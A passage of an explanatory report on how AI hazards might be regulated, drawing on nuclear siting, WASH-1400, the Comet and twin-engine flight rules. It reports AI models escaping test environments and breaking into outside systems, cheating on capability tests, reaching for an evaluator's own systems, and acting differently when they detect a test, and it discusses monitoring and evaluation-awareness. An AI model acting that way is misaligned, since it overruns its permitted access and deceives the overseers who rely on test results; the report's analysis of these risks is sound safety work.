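Even the number of incidents is uncertain. The governor's office refers to "dozens" of recent cases in which models escaped test environments, several times as many as the table lists. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents reported in the news, which has two entries for Meta's intrusion. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions changes to the victim's system, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During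 Testing* (2026) reports that no damage occurred. Anyone counting entries would count the intrusion twice and might class it as two different kinds of incident.

The frequency of harm also depends heavily on the denominator, as Anthropic's figures show. Its first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The fourth incident brings the total to seven, and seven in 481 million transcripts is about one in 69 million. When Anthropic recreated a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. This last figure is the most useful to a planner because it describes what happens once the dangerous situation arises, but it doesn't measure how often that situation will arise.

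For catastrophes, the count so far is zero. Statisticians have a simple rule for this case, known as the rule of three. Suppose that every release of a frontier model has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, and that the releases are independent. The probability that *n* releases all pass safely is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on *p*, set that probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

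Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

Thirty releases without a catastrophe are therefore consistent with a risk of up to about 10% per release (9.5% exactly). The true risk could be far lower than this upper bound, but if it were 5%, thirty releases would still pass without a catastrophe about one time in five. Lowering the upper bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe. Airlines can learn from a clean record much faster because they make tens of millions of flights a year.

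The evidence doesn't support even the 10% bound, because the bound's assumptions don't hold. A new model can usually do things the last one couldn't, so the probability of an accident isn't constant. Thirty cars crossing a bridge safely don't show that it will hold a loaded lorry. The probability can also fall, as in Anthropic's recreated tests, where two newer models took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time. Releases aren't independent either, since developers share training methods and suppliers, as the Irregular cases showed. And a model released last month can't yet be counted as a completed trial, because people may find a dangerous use for it next year.

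The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed any event. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the sabotage risk from its Claude Opus 4.6 model and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't been in public use for weeks "without major incidents". An early version of the same model had broken into outside systems during a test in January, and Anthropic didn't discover this until August. METR was referring to public use, so its conclusion may well have been right, but a lack of known incidents is weaker evidence of safety when incidents can go unnoticed for months.

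### How far is there a science of AI failure?

Engineers who lack frequencies can still work out how a system might fail. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applies a method that aviation, carmakers, railways and defence already use. STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis) treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as its designer intended. It has four stages:

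1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, meaning the conditions that could lead to those losses.
2. They draw a map of who or what controls each process, including people, teams and software, with the commands that go out and the feedback that comes back.
3. They take each command and ask whether it would be dangerous if nobody gave it, if someone gave it in the wrong circumstances, if it came too early, too late or out of order, or if it lasted for the wrong length of time.
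4. They work out what could cause each dangerous case, such as missing feedback or two teams that each expect the other to act.

The 2026 incidents fit this method fairly well. In the Irregular cases, nobody effectively gave the command "disconnect the test from the internet", because the parties had misunderstood each other. OpenAI gave the command "stop the test" too late, because what one team saw in May didn't reach the people making decisions in July. An analyst could have raised both possibilities without any accident record, though that is easy to say in hindsight, and a real analysis would also have produced many possibilities that never happened.

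Mylius found that developers' safety frameworks didn't describe any systematic method of this kind. They mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, which can produce good ideas but offer no way to check what the participants forgot. Doing better may take only modest effort. In a pilot study at Google on the reliability of its services, two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

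That study covered ordinary software, though, and Mylius's application of STPA to AI is a worked example on a hypothetical system. The example shows that analysts can use STPA on frontier AI, and that it can reveal causes a less structured discussion might miss. Nobody has yet measured whether using it there reduces accidents. STPA also lists possible failures but not their probabilities, so a developer still has to decide which ones deserve money and attention.

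The larger gap is in understanding the model itself. An engineer who analyses a chlorine valve knows what moisture does to the metal and roughly how fast. Anthropic can measure biased reasoning in a test, and has found that extra alignment training reduces it there, but can't yet explain why one model reasons this way much more than another. Analysts using STPA can still treat the model as a component that might misuse any access it has, and look for controls that don't depend on its good behaviour. Isolating a test from the internet is one such control, provided someone checks that there is no connection before the test begins.

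## How were nuclear power and aviation regulated before they had accident records?

American regulators began licensing private nuclear power stations in the mid-1950s, and the worst accident at one of them, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, was in 1979. For most of that time, officials had very little accident experience to help them decide how close a reactor could stand to a city and what should surround it. They could use physics to estimate the effects of an accident but not its likelihood, so they were cautious, relying at first on empty land around reactors and later on steel and concrete containment.

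Aviation is a weaker precedent than it seems, because aircraft crashed often from the beginning. Two narrower cases are still useful: a new jet whose tests masked a fatal flaw, and a limit on ocean flights that regulators relaxed in steps.

### Trials on paper

In June 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that then owned every American reactor, set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee under the physicist Edward Teller. According to Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom* (1984), Teller thought the usual method of trial and error could not be used for reactors. He said "the trials had to be on paper because actual errors could be catastrophic". He reasoned that a mistake in a car might kill ten people, but a reactor that released its contents in the wrong place could endanger a whole city.

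The committee asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and to add equipment that would prevent it. Its members then tried to think of a worse one, and they judged the analysis inadequate if they found a plausible accident that the designers had missed.

By 1951 the AEC had turned this exercise into a written document, the hazards summary report. The designers had to describe the reactor and how they would run it, list every known hazard with the calculations and experiments behind their assessment, and estimate how much radioactive material a failure would release. They also had to cover the local weather, drainage, earthquakes and population. A chlorine operator identifies hazards in much the same way today, but can also look up accidents at other plants.

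The first engineer on Teller's reactor safety committee told him that safeguards should rest on experience, and that reactors were too new for anyone to have enough of it. He resigned after one meeting, citing other duties. The committee continued without him, and Teller's friends nicknamed it the Committee for Reactor Prevention. People who say that AI has no record of incidents to plan from are making much the same objection as the engineer.

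### What physics could settle

In 1955 McCullough, Mills and Teller, three members of the committee, by then renamed the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, explained their reasoning to an international conference in *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*. They acknowledged that they had almost no accident statistics of the kind an insurer would use, so deciding what risk was acceptable took judgement. But they could already calculate a good deal about how a reactor would fail.

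One calculation concerned heat. When operators stop the chain reaction, the radioactive remains of split atoms (fission products) keep producing heat. McCullough and colleagues gave a formula for a reactor that has run for a long time:

*P* = 0.07 × *P*₀ × *t*^(−0.2)

Here *P*₀ is the normal heat output and *t* is the number of seconds since shutdown. A reactor with a normal heat output of 250 megawatts still produces 17.5 megawatts one second after shutdown and about 1.8 megawatts a day later. If the cooling fails, that may be enough to melt the fuel. Engineers therefore knew long before any commercial station had lost its main cooling supply that a reactor needed a backup.

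Another calculation estimated how fast power would rise if a fault let the chain reaction grow out of control. It ignored the small share of neutrons that emerge late. Power multiplies by about 2.7 every *l*/*k* seconds, where *l* is the time in seconds from one generation of neutrons to the next and *k* is the fractional surplus of neutrons in each generation. For a large reactor, *l* might be a thousandth of a second, and McCullough and colleagues took 0.01 as a reasonable value for *k*. Power then multiplies by 2.7 every tenth of a second and by about a thousand in 0.7 seconds. No operator can react that fast, so shutdown has to be automatic.

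Engineers could also test some failures cheaply. In certain water-cooled designs, a sudden power surge should boil the water, making it less dense and stopping the reaction. They had successfully tested this on real reactors.

McCullough and colleagues also didn't know how violently molten uranium would react with water, or whether escaping material would drift as gas or particles. They compared a reactor to an explosives factory and a poison factory under one roof, and recommended enclosing it in a gas-tight building.

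### Seventeen miles of empty land

The committee's earliest answer to the open questions was distance. By 1948 it had a rule of thumb for the radius around a reactor in which nobody should live:

*R* = 0.01 × √*P*

*R* is in miles and *P* is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. The committee assumed that half of the fission products would escape in a cloud, with no building to contain them. After allowing for weather and evacuation time, it set the radius so that a person at the edge would receive 300 roentgens, a dose high enough to kill some of those exposed.

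For a small reactor of 10 megawatts (10,000 kilowatts), the radius is one mile. A large modern power station produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, roughly a third of which becomes electricity. The square root of 3,000,000 kilowatts is about 1,732, so the radius is 17.3 miles. The owner would have to control the whole circle, which covers about 940 square miles, roughly three times the land area of New York City.

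The government could find that much empty land in Idaho or the dry interior of Washington State, but a power company couldn't, and it wanted its station near its customers because transmission lines were expensive. The required area also grew in direct proportion to a reactor's power, so the rule would have become harder to follow as reactors got larger.

In the early 1950s, General Electric engineers got around the problem by enclosing a reactor in a large steel shell. They were building it for the AEC at West Milton, New York, within 30 miles of Albany. Almost every American power reactor designed afterwards had a containment building of some kind. In 1956 the AEC's general manager told Congress that containment would probably replace or supplement isolation.

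Relying on containment buildings instead of distance made commercial nuclear power practical, but it meant that safety depended on the building working. Distance protects people even if every machine on the site fails. Builders could pump a containment building full of air and measure how fast it leaked, but they couldn't test it with a melting core.

### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build the Fermi reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, a much less familiar design than the water-cooled reactors in earlier applications. The safeguards committee reported that there wasn't enough information to be sure the reactor could run there "without public hazard". The Atomic Energy Commission, which had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, refused to give the governor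 of Michigan a copy of the report.

In August the commissioners voted three to one to let construction start. They called the permit "conditional" to show that the company would have to settle the safety questions before it could operate (Walker and Wellock, 2010, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*). Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC wouldn't ordinarily issue a permit on this basis, but he thought that waiting might delay a very important programme.

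A group of trade unions challenged the permit and won in the appeals court. In June 1961 the Supreme Court reversed the ruling, seven to two. It held that the AEC could put off its final finding on safety until the company applied for an operating licence, and that any money the company spent before then was at its own risk. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, expected that once the company had invested millions, the AEC would be under pressure to grant the licence.

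Both sides had a point. Some of the missing information could only come from further design work and tests, and the AEC could still refuse the licence. But a regulator finds it much harder to refuse a finished power station than one that exists only on paper. A frontier developer faces the same pressure if it finishes an expensive training run before testing the model for dangerous abilities, except that the developer itself decides whether to go ahead.

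The reactor started up in 1963. In October 1966, a loose piece of zirconium blocked coolant and part of the fuel melted. The metal came from a lining the designers had added late as a safety measure. Nobody was hurt, and very little radioactive material escaped.

### The maximum credible accident

To rely on containment, the AEC had to decide which accident a building should be able to withstand. Planning for the worst conceivable accident would have limited reactors to sites hundreds of miles from a town, and assuming that every safeguard worked would have allowed them anywhere. Officials chose a standard between these extremes, the "maximum credible accident", which was the most hazardous release that a single equipment failure or operator error could cause.

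For water-cooled reactors, regulators took the worst credible accident to be a complete break in a major pipe. The cooling water would flash into steam, the fuel would melt, and part of the radioactive material would escape into the containment building. They assumed that the building would hold and leak 0.1% of its contents a day.

The AEC's 1962 siting rule used this accident to set three distances:

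- Around the reactor was an exclusion area under the owner's control. A person standing at its edge for the first two hours of the accident should receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body (the rem is a unit of radiation dose) or 300 rem to the thyroid gland.
- Beyond that came a zone with few enough residents to evacuate or otherwise protect. Its outer edge was the point where a person would stay within the same limits for the whole accident.
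- The nearest town of more than about 25,000 people had to be at least a third further away than the edge of that zone.

The 25-rem limit came from an existing recommendation on the emergency dose a radiation worker could accept once in a lifetime. Mazuzan and Walker call the thyroid limit completely arbitrary, and a scientist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory argued it should be half as high.

Regulators argued for years about whether to publish numbers like these. The AEC withdrew a 1959 proposal after power companies complained that fixed distances would stick in the public's mind. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Reactor Site Criteria* (1960) objected that nobody could prove the numbers by experiment, so they would give a false sense of certainty and might discourage work on better ones. Clifford Beck, who drafted the rule for the AEC's staff, thought companies would instead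 do more research to show that their reactors deserved better numbers. The two sides compromised by describing the numbers as guides.

The table compares the minimum exclusion distances under the 1948 formula and the 1962 guide with the actual distances at three early power stations.

| Reactor | Heat output | 1948 formula | 1962 guide | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden, Illinois | 630 megawatts | 7.9 miles | 0.5 miles | 0.5 miles |
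| Indian Point, New York | 585 megawatts | 7.6 miles | 0.48 miles | 0.3 miles |
| Elk River, Minnesota | 58 megawatts | 2.4 miles | 0.22 miles | 0.23 miles |

The AEC had approved all three sites before it wrote the rule, and its staff said they were putting existing practice into words. Indian Point fell short of the guide, but the AEC accepted its double containment as compensation. The close match therefore mostly shows that officials had chosen assumptions that fitted their earlier decisions, and it is not evidence that half a mile was safe.

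The safeguards committee was stricter about unfamiliar designs. Its chairman wrote in *Site Criteria for Nuclear Reactors* (Silverman, 1960) that a novel reactor should go on an isolated site, with more isolation the less certain it was to behave safely. Even a familiar design needed at least three independent physical barriers, unless the applicant could show that the reactor couldn't breach fewer. The committee also rejected the idea that reactor accidents were acceptable if they did no more damage than accidents in other industries, because it didn't know the probability of an accident well enough to make the comparison and the country didn't yet need nuclear power in the way it needed older industries.

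The assumption that the containment would hold lasted only a few years. In 1966, while reviewing larger reactors for Dresden and Indian Point, experts realised that a molten core of that size might melt through its steel vessel and then breach the containment building. The barriers were no longer independent, because the same event could defeat all of them. Regulators responded mainly by demanding more reliable emergency cooling to keep the core from melting. Because they now had to argue that a disaster was improbable, they needed an estimate of its probability.

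### Guessing at the odds

In 1957, while Congress was considering a law on nuclear insurance, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory studied for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) how much harm the worst reactor accident might do. Their report, WASH-740, estimated that an accident could kill up to 3,400 people and cause up to $7 billion in property damage if the cooling and the containment both failed.

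The researchers based those figures on the amount of radioactive material in a reactor and on what scientists knew about wind and radiation, although they warned that many of their inputs were expert judgement. For the probability, they had only a poll of experts, whose answers were around one in a million per reactor per year. The AEC conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of that probability.

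A 1965 update raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had grown. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two attempts to estimate the probability of such an accident. A contractor used the small amount of operating data to set an upper limit of one major accident per 500 years of reactor operation. With the thousand reactors that planners then expected, that could have meant two a year. Another estimate, which combined judgement with failure data, ranged from one accident per 100 million years of reactor operation to one per 10 million billion years.

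The AEC's regulatory staff concluded that the estimates were useless, and the agency didn't publish the update until 1973, after a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue. Estimates of an accident's consequences can be much more reliable than estimates of its probability. Brookhaven's work on consequences was rough but usable, while estimates of probability differed by a factor of trillions.

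### Adding up component failures

In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again. His Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, appeared in draft in 1974 and in final form in 1975. There had been too few meltdowns to calculate how often they happen, but pumps, valves and switches failed often, in power stations and elsewhere. Rasmussen's team tried to estimate the probability of a meltdown from the failure rates of such parts.

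Nuclear safety analysts combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and traces it back to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. They gave each part a failure rate and combined the rates through both trees.

In an invented example, a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and either of two pumps can supply emergency water. Each pump fails once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 attempts, and the fuel overheats once in 10 million reactor-years. If a shared cause, such as a fire, also disables both pumps once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of losing both rises to about 11 in 10,000, and the fuel overheats about once in 900,000 reactor-years. An analysis that overlooked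 the shared cause would make the accident seem about eleven times less likely than it is.

Experts had disagreed widely a few years earlier about failures with a shared cause. General Electric put the chance that a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail when needed at about one in 400 trillion, while the AEC's staff thought it was about one in a thousand. A single manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany. In 1975 a worker looking for air leaks with a lit candle at the Browns Ferry station in Alabama set fire to the seal around some cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work that year.

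The AEC sponsored WASH-1400 and expected it to confirm that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event. Rasmussen had given the commissioners a rough figure of that size in 1973. The draft put the probability at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, about sixty times higher. It also found that most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause. These contributed more than the sudden break of a large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on for more than a decade.

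The study drew heavy criticism, especially for an executive summary that set its uncertain figures beside well-measured risks such as air crashes. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the method but not the numbers. The group couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but it was sure the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. It criticised the thin data on some components, parts of the statistics, and the treatment of failures with a shared cause and of human behaviour during accidents. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable.

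Two months later a relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. It was a small leak made worse by human error, the kind of accident that WASH-1400 had identified.

WASH-1400's probability estimate has also fit the accident record better than the one-in-a-million figure it replaced. It put the risk at one meltdown per 17,000 reactor-years. The world's power reactors had run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years by the mid-2020s, so about 1.2 meltdowns would be expected at that rate. Large power stations have had three accidents with severe melting: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. If such accidents happen at random at the WASH-1400 rate, the chance of three or more is about 12%, so the estimate was probably somewhat optimistic but is still consistent with the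 record. At one in a million per reactor-year, the chance of three or more would be about one in 750,000.

The comparison is rough because Rasmussen's team analysed two American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design. The tsunami at Fukushima, again a shared cause, led to meltdowns in three reactors, so the total is five if each reactor is counted separately.

### Aircraft crashed from the start

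Unlike nuclear power, aviation had an accident record before the federal government regulated its safety. By the time Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, more than thirty airmail pilots had died in crashes, and the industry wanted federal rules because it thought passengers would otherwise stay away. The act made the Department of Commerce responsible for certifying aircraft, licensing pilots, investigating accidents and publishing their causes. Each crash killed few people compared with a reactor disaster, so regulators could learn from real errors in a way that Teller thought was impossible for nuclear power.

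A long record of crashes didn't protect airlines from a new kind of failure, though. The British de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. It flew much higher than most earlier airliners, so its cabin had to hold more pressure, and the metal stretched slightly on every flight. In January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. Investigators couldn't find the cause, so the airline fixed everything they suspected, mainly fire risks, and resumed flights in March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

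Engineers at Farnborough then put a whole Comet in a water tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including those the aircraft had already made. Cracks had grown from the corner of an opening in the skin, a process called metal fatigue. The two lost aircraft had each made roughly 1,000 flights.

De Havilland had tested the Comet's cabin for metal fatigue before the crashes, and one test section survived more than 15,000 cycles of pressure. But engineers had already used that section for a strength test at about twice the normal pressure. The overload compressed the metal around the weak points, which slowed later cracking and made the section tougher than any aircraft in service. The later tank test was cheap compared with a crash, and it revealed the weakness because it used an ordinary aircraft.

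### Permission in steps

Regulators used twin-engine airliners' record in safer conditions to permit flights in riskier ones. From 1953, American rules generally kept these aircraft within 60 minutes' flight of a suitable airport, measured at their speed on one engine. This ruled out the most direct routes across many oceans. The limit dated from the era of piston engines, which failed fairly often, and jet engines turned out to be much more reliable.

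In 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration began to let approved combinations of twin-engine aircraft, engine and airline fly up to 120 minutes from a suitable airport, and in 1988 it extended the limit to 180 minutes. To qualify, the engines could shut down in flight no more than about once in 20,000 engine-hours for the 120-minute limit and once in 50,000 for the 180-minute limit. An airline normally had to fly under the 120-minute limit for a year before applying for the longer one.

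If each engine shuts down once every 50,000 hours on average, a twin-engine plane has about a one in 3,000 chance of losing an engine on an eight-hour flight. The chance that the other engine then fails during a three-hour diversion is about 6 in 100,000. If the failures are independent, both engines fail on roughly one flight in 50 million. But engine failures aren't always independent. In 1983 mechanics left the same oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet, and all three stopped over the sea near Miami. The crew restarted one and landed safely. Regulators therefore also limit when one mechanic can do the same job on both engines of a twin-engine plane used for long flights.

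The method worked because losing one engine is usually harmless and happens often enough for its rate to be measured. Airlines had flown millions of engine-hours on routes that always stayed near an airport.

### Which of these does AI have?

The sceptics are partly right, because AI developers have nothing equivalent to the formula for the heat a reactor produces after shutdown. Teller's committee had no accident record to study, but it did understand how reactors worked.

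Component failure data could help developers assess the ordinary equipment around a model, such as network barriers, access controls and alarms, which fail often enough to count. Ensuring that safeguards fail independently is harder. If a developer uses a copy of a model to monitor it for misbehaviour, a flaw in the model may cause both to fail, much as one fire can disable two pumps.

Developers can run trials far more cheaply than aircraft makers can, but trials can mislead when the thing tested differs from the thing in service, as happened with the Comet. Anthropic's models attacked real systems in 2026 partly because they reasoned that they were in a simulation, so a model's behavior in a test may depend on whether it concludes that it is being tested. Permission in steps would suit AI fairly well: a developer could give a model more access as its record on less dangerous work grew.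 But that record would apply only to that model, and a much more capable successor would have to start again near the beginning, as a new kind of engine does.

Of these methods, caution requires the least knowledge. The safeguards committee's principle that an unfamiliar design belongs further from people can be applied quite easily to AI, by running an unfamiliar model on isolated computers with few users and no internet access. Such precautions cost the developer money, but the AEC could insist on them for reactors because nobody could legally run a private one without its licence.

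## Can AI hazards be measured the way industrial hazards are?

Officials could keep early reactors away from cities without knowing how likely an accident was. Most industrial safety plans rely on more exact measures, because an inspector needs a number to compare the plant with. Frontier developers mostly write their capability thresholds in words, then use test results to decide whether a model has reached them. Those tests can now show fairly convincingly that a model has a dangerous ability. They are much worse at showing that it lacks one, and there is no agreed way to turn either result into a probability of harm.

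### Four industrial numbers

The Seveso thresholds for chlorine, 10 tonnes for the lower tier and 25 for the upper, only determine which duties apply. Nine tonnes can still kill people, and 25 tonnes is much more dangerous next to a school than in open country. Tonnage works as a hazard proxy because a plant can't release more chlorine than it holds, and toxicologists know what the gas does to people at a given concentration.

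A firm can't avoid the upper tier by spreading the hazard over several toxic chemicals. The operator divides the quantity of each by its threshold and adds up the results. Ammonia has an upper threshold of 200 tonnes, so for a site with 15 tonnes of chlorine and 100 tonnes of ammonia the sum is:

15/25 + 100/200 = 1.1

Any total of 1 or more makes it an upper-tier site.

In a dairy, the limit applies to the process. The usual continuous method of pasteurisation keeps milk at 72°C or above for at least 15 seconds. Heat kills a roughly constant share of the surviving bacteria each second. If *D* is the time needed to kill 90% of them at that temperature, the share still alive after *t* seconds is 10^(−*t*/*D*). If *D* is three seconds, 15 seconds of heating leaves one bacterium in 100,000 alive. If the milk is too cool, a valve sends it back for reheating, and a recorder logs the temperature.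 An inspector can also test the finished milk for an enzyme that proper heating destroys.

Core damage frequency is the estimated chance per year that a reactor's fuel overheats and suffers severe damage. Engineers calculate it much as WASH-1400 did. The American benchmark is one in 10,000 per reactor per year, so a hundred reactors that just met it would average about one damaged core a century. The NRC also uses the figure to judge smaller changes, such as testing a pump less often, and generally treats an increase of less than one in a million per year as very small. Core damage frequency can't be measured directly, but the NRC can check an operator's calculation using its own risk models of the plants.

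### Where one in a billion comes from

Aviation regulators expect any system failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. They reached that figure in three steps:

1. Airliners had historically suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, from all causes.
2. Investigators traced roughly a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's own systems, which makes one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse.
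3. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 different system failures that could each destroy it, and gave each an equal share of the total.

The result is 10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The 100 is a round guess, so the standard is partly a convention. Under this standard, most such failures should never happen to any aircraft of a given type. A thousand airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulate 90 million flight hours, and a failure at this rate has about a 9% chance of occurring in that time.

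Aircraft manufacturers cannot prove through test flights that a failure will occur less than once per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, that would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft in continuous flight. Engineers instead estimate the rate by combining the failure rates of components, as nuclear analysts do.

Regulators don't apply this arithmetic to software, because an error makes every copy fail the same way under the same conditions. They rely on the development standard described earlier. So even aviation, the usual model for numerical safety, sets a numerical target only for the function as a whole and requires a set process for developing its code.

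A regulator can use numbers like these if they have a known link to harm, someone else can repeat the measurement, and the result doesn't depend on the firm's goodwill. The tonnage and the temperature meet these conditions easily. The two probabilities meet them less well, since firms do most of the analysis. Boeing, for example, classed an unwanted activation of a new flight-control function on the 737 MAX as "major", two levels below catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would react correctly within seconds. The one-in-a-billion limit therefore didn't apply. One 737 MAX crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

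### From a test result to a decision

A model reaches Critical, the highest cyber threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if it can find and build working attacks on previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

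Each part of that definition leaves room for judgement, including how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a target must be to count as "hardened". Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model did well enough in preliminary tests that the company said it couldn't rule out Critical capability. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High, the level below.

OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards. According to its safety overview, it monitored everything the model did, including its written reasoning, and required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. It also trained the model to refuse more attacks on its safeguards. OpenAI reports that in tests where people tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%. OpenAI also treated accounts that looked risky more strictly. It then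 released the model to a limited group of organisations and later to paying users.

The decision therefore went from a test of ability to a rating, then to safeguards, a test of those safeguards and a release. The threshold defines a dangerous ability, but not how high a refusal rate must be before release is safe. The dairy's limit, by contrast, specifies the treatment that makes the milk acceptable.

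Anthropic took a similar approach to biological weapons. Its 2025 threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use such weapons. In a trial that Anthropic described when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only ordinary internet resources scored 25% on average, and people who also had the model scored 63%. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold, so it released the model with stronger security and filters.

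To turn a written plan into a weapon, an attacker would need materials, laboratory skill and the luck to escape notice. The trial measured none of these. The safeguards can fail too. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content, had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the document. A chlorine plant could also leave a gas detector broken for months, but an inspector with a canister of test gas would find the fault in minutes.

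### Tests can't easily show that a model is safe

Both companies acted because they couldn't rule out a danger. That is sensible, because completing a dangerous task shows that a model has the ability, but failing may only mean that the testers gave it poor tools, too little time or badly written instructions.

METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model couldn't do. Mythos 5 solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tested, and METR concluded that the tasks couldn't put an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR would have needed to write harder tasks to find one. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, so that test can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model.

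The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried another scale, which rates a cyber task by how long it takes a human expert. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task the best models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then performed well above the faster trend, so AISI can repeat the measurement but can't reliably predict the next result.

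Test scores can also be too high, because cheating can make a model seem better at the intended task than it is. AISI found models cheating in its capability tests, and it treats its count of attempts as a minimum because its monitor may have missed some. In one case, a setup error had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own test systems. Cheating may still reveal a different dangerous skill.

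### The December network tests

AISI's most demanding cyber test so far is a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the test's purpose as finding out whether a model can independently discover and use a route into a well-designed network. Unlike earlier AISI networks, Zero Energy had no weakness built in for the model to find.

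AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The results were:

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
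| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its test networks before. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to withstand the models for much longer.

Twelve successes in twelve attempts is strong evidence even though the sample is small. If the true success rate were below about 78%, a run of twelve would happen less than 5% of the time (0.78¹² is about 0.05). But that rate applies only to the test conditions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a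 real company.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the results a rapid advance since April, when a model first completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. AISI also considers the results to support OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical. Irregular's earlier outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, was less alarming. It found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every network attack simulation but in no attack on a fully hardened target. The two results are compatible because the tests were different and "hardened" has no fixed meaning, but anyone who had treated Irregular's result as the limit of the model's ability would have underestimated it.

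Running such tests is also dangerous, unlike weighing chlorine. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one of its tests acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming most work about two months later, including monitoring during tests and tighter control of internet access.

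### When a model recognises the test

Inspecting a tank of chlorine doesn't change how much it weighs, but an AI model may behave differently if it detects that it is being evaluated. Researchers call this detection evaluation awareness.

Industry has faced this problem before. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the difference by driving cars fitted with portable instruments, and the European Union later added road tests to its laboratory tests. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model can learn to tell tests from real work without anyone at the company intending it.

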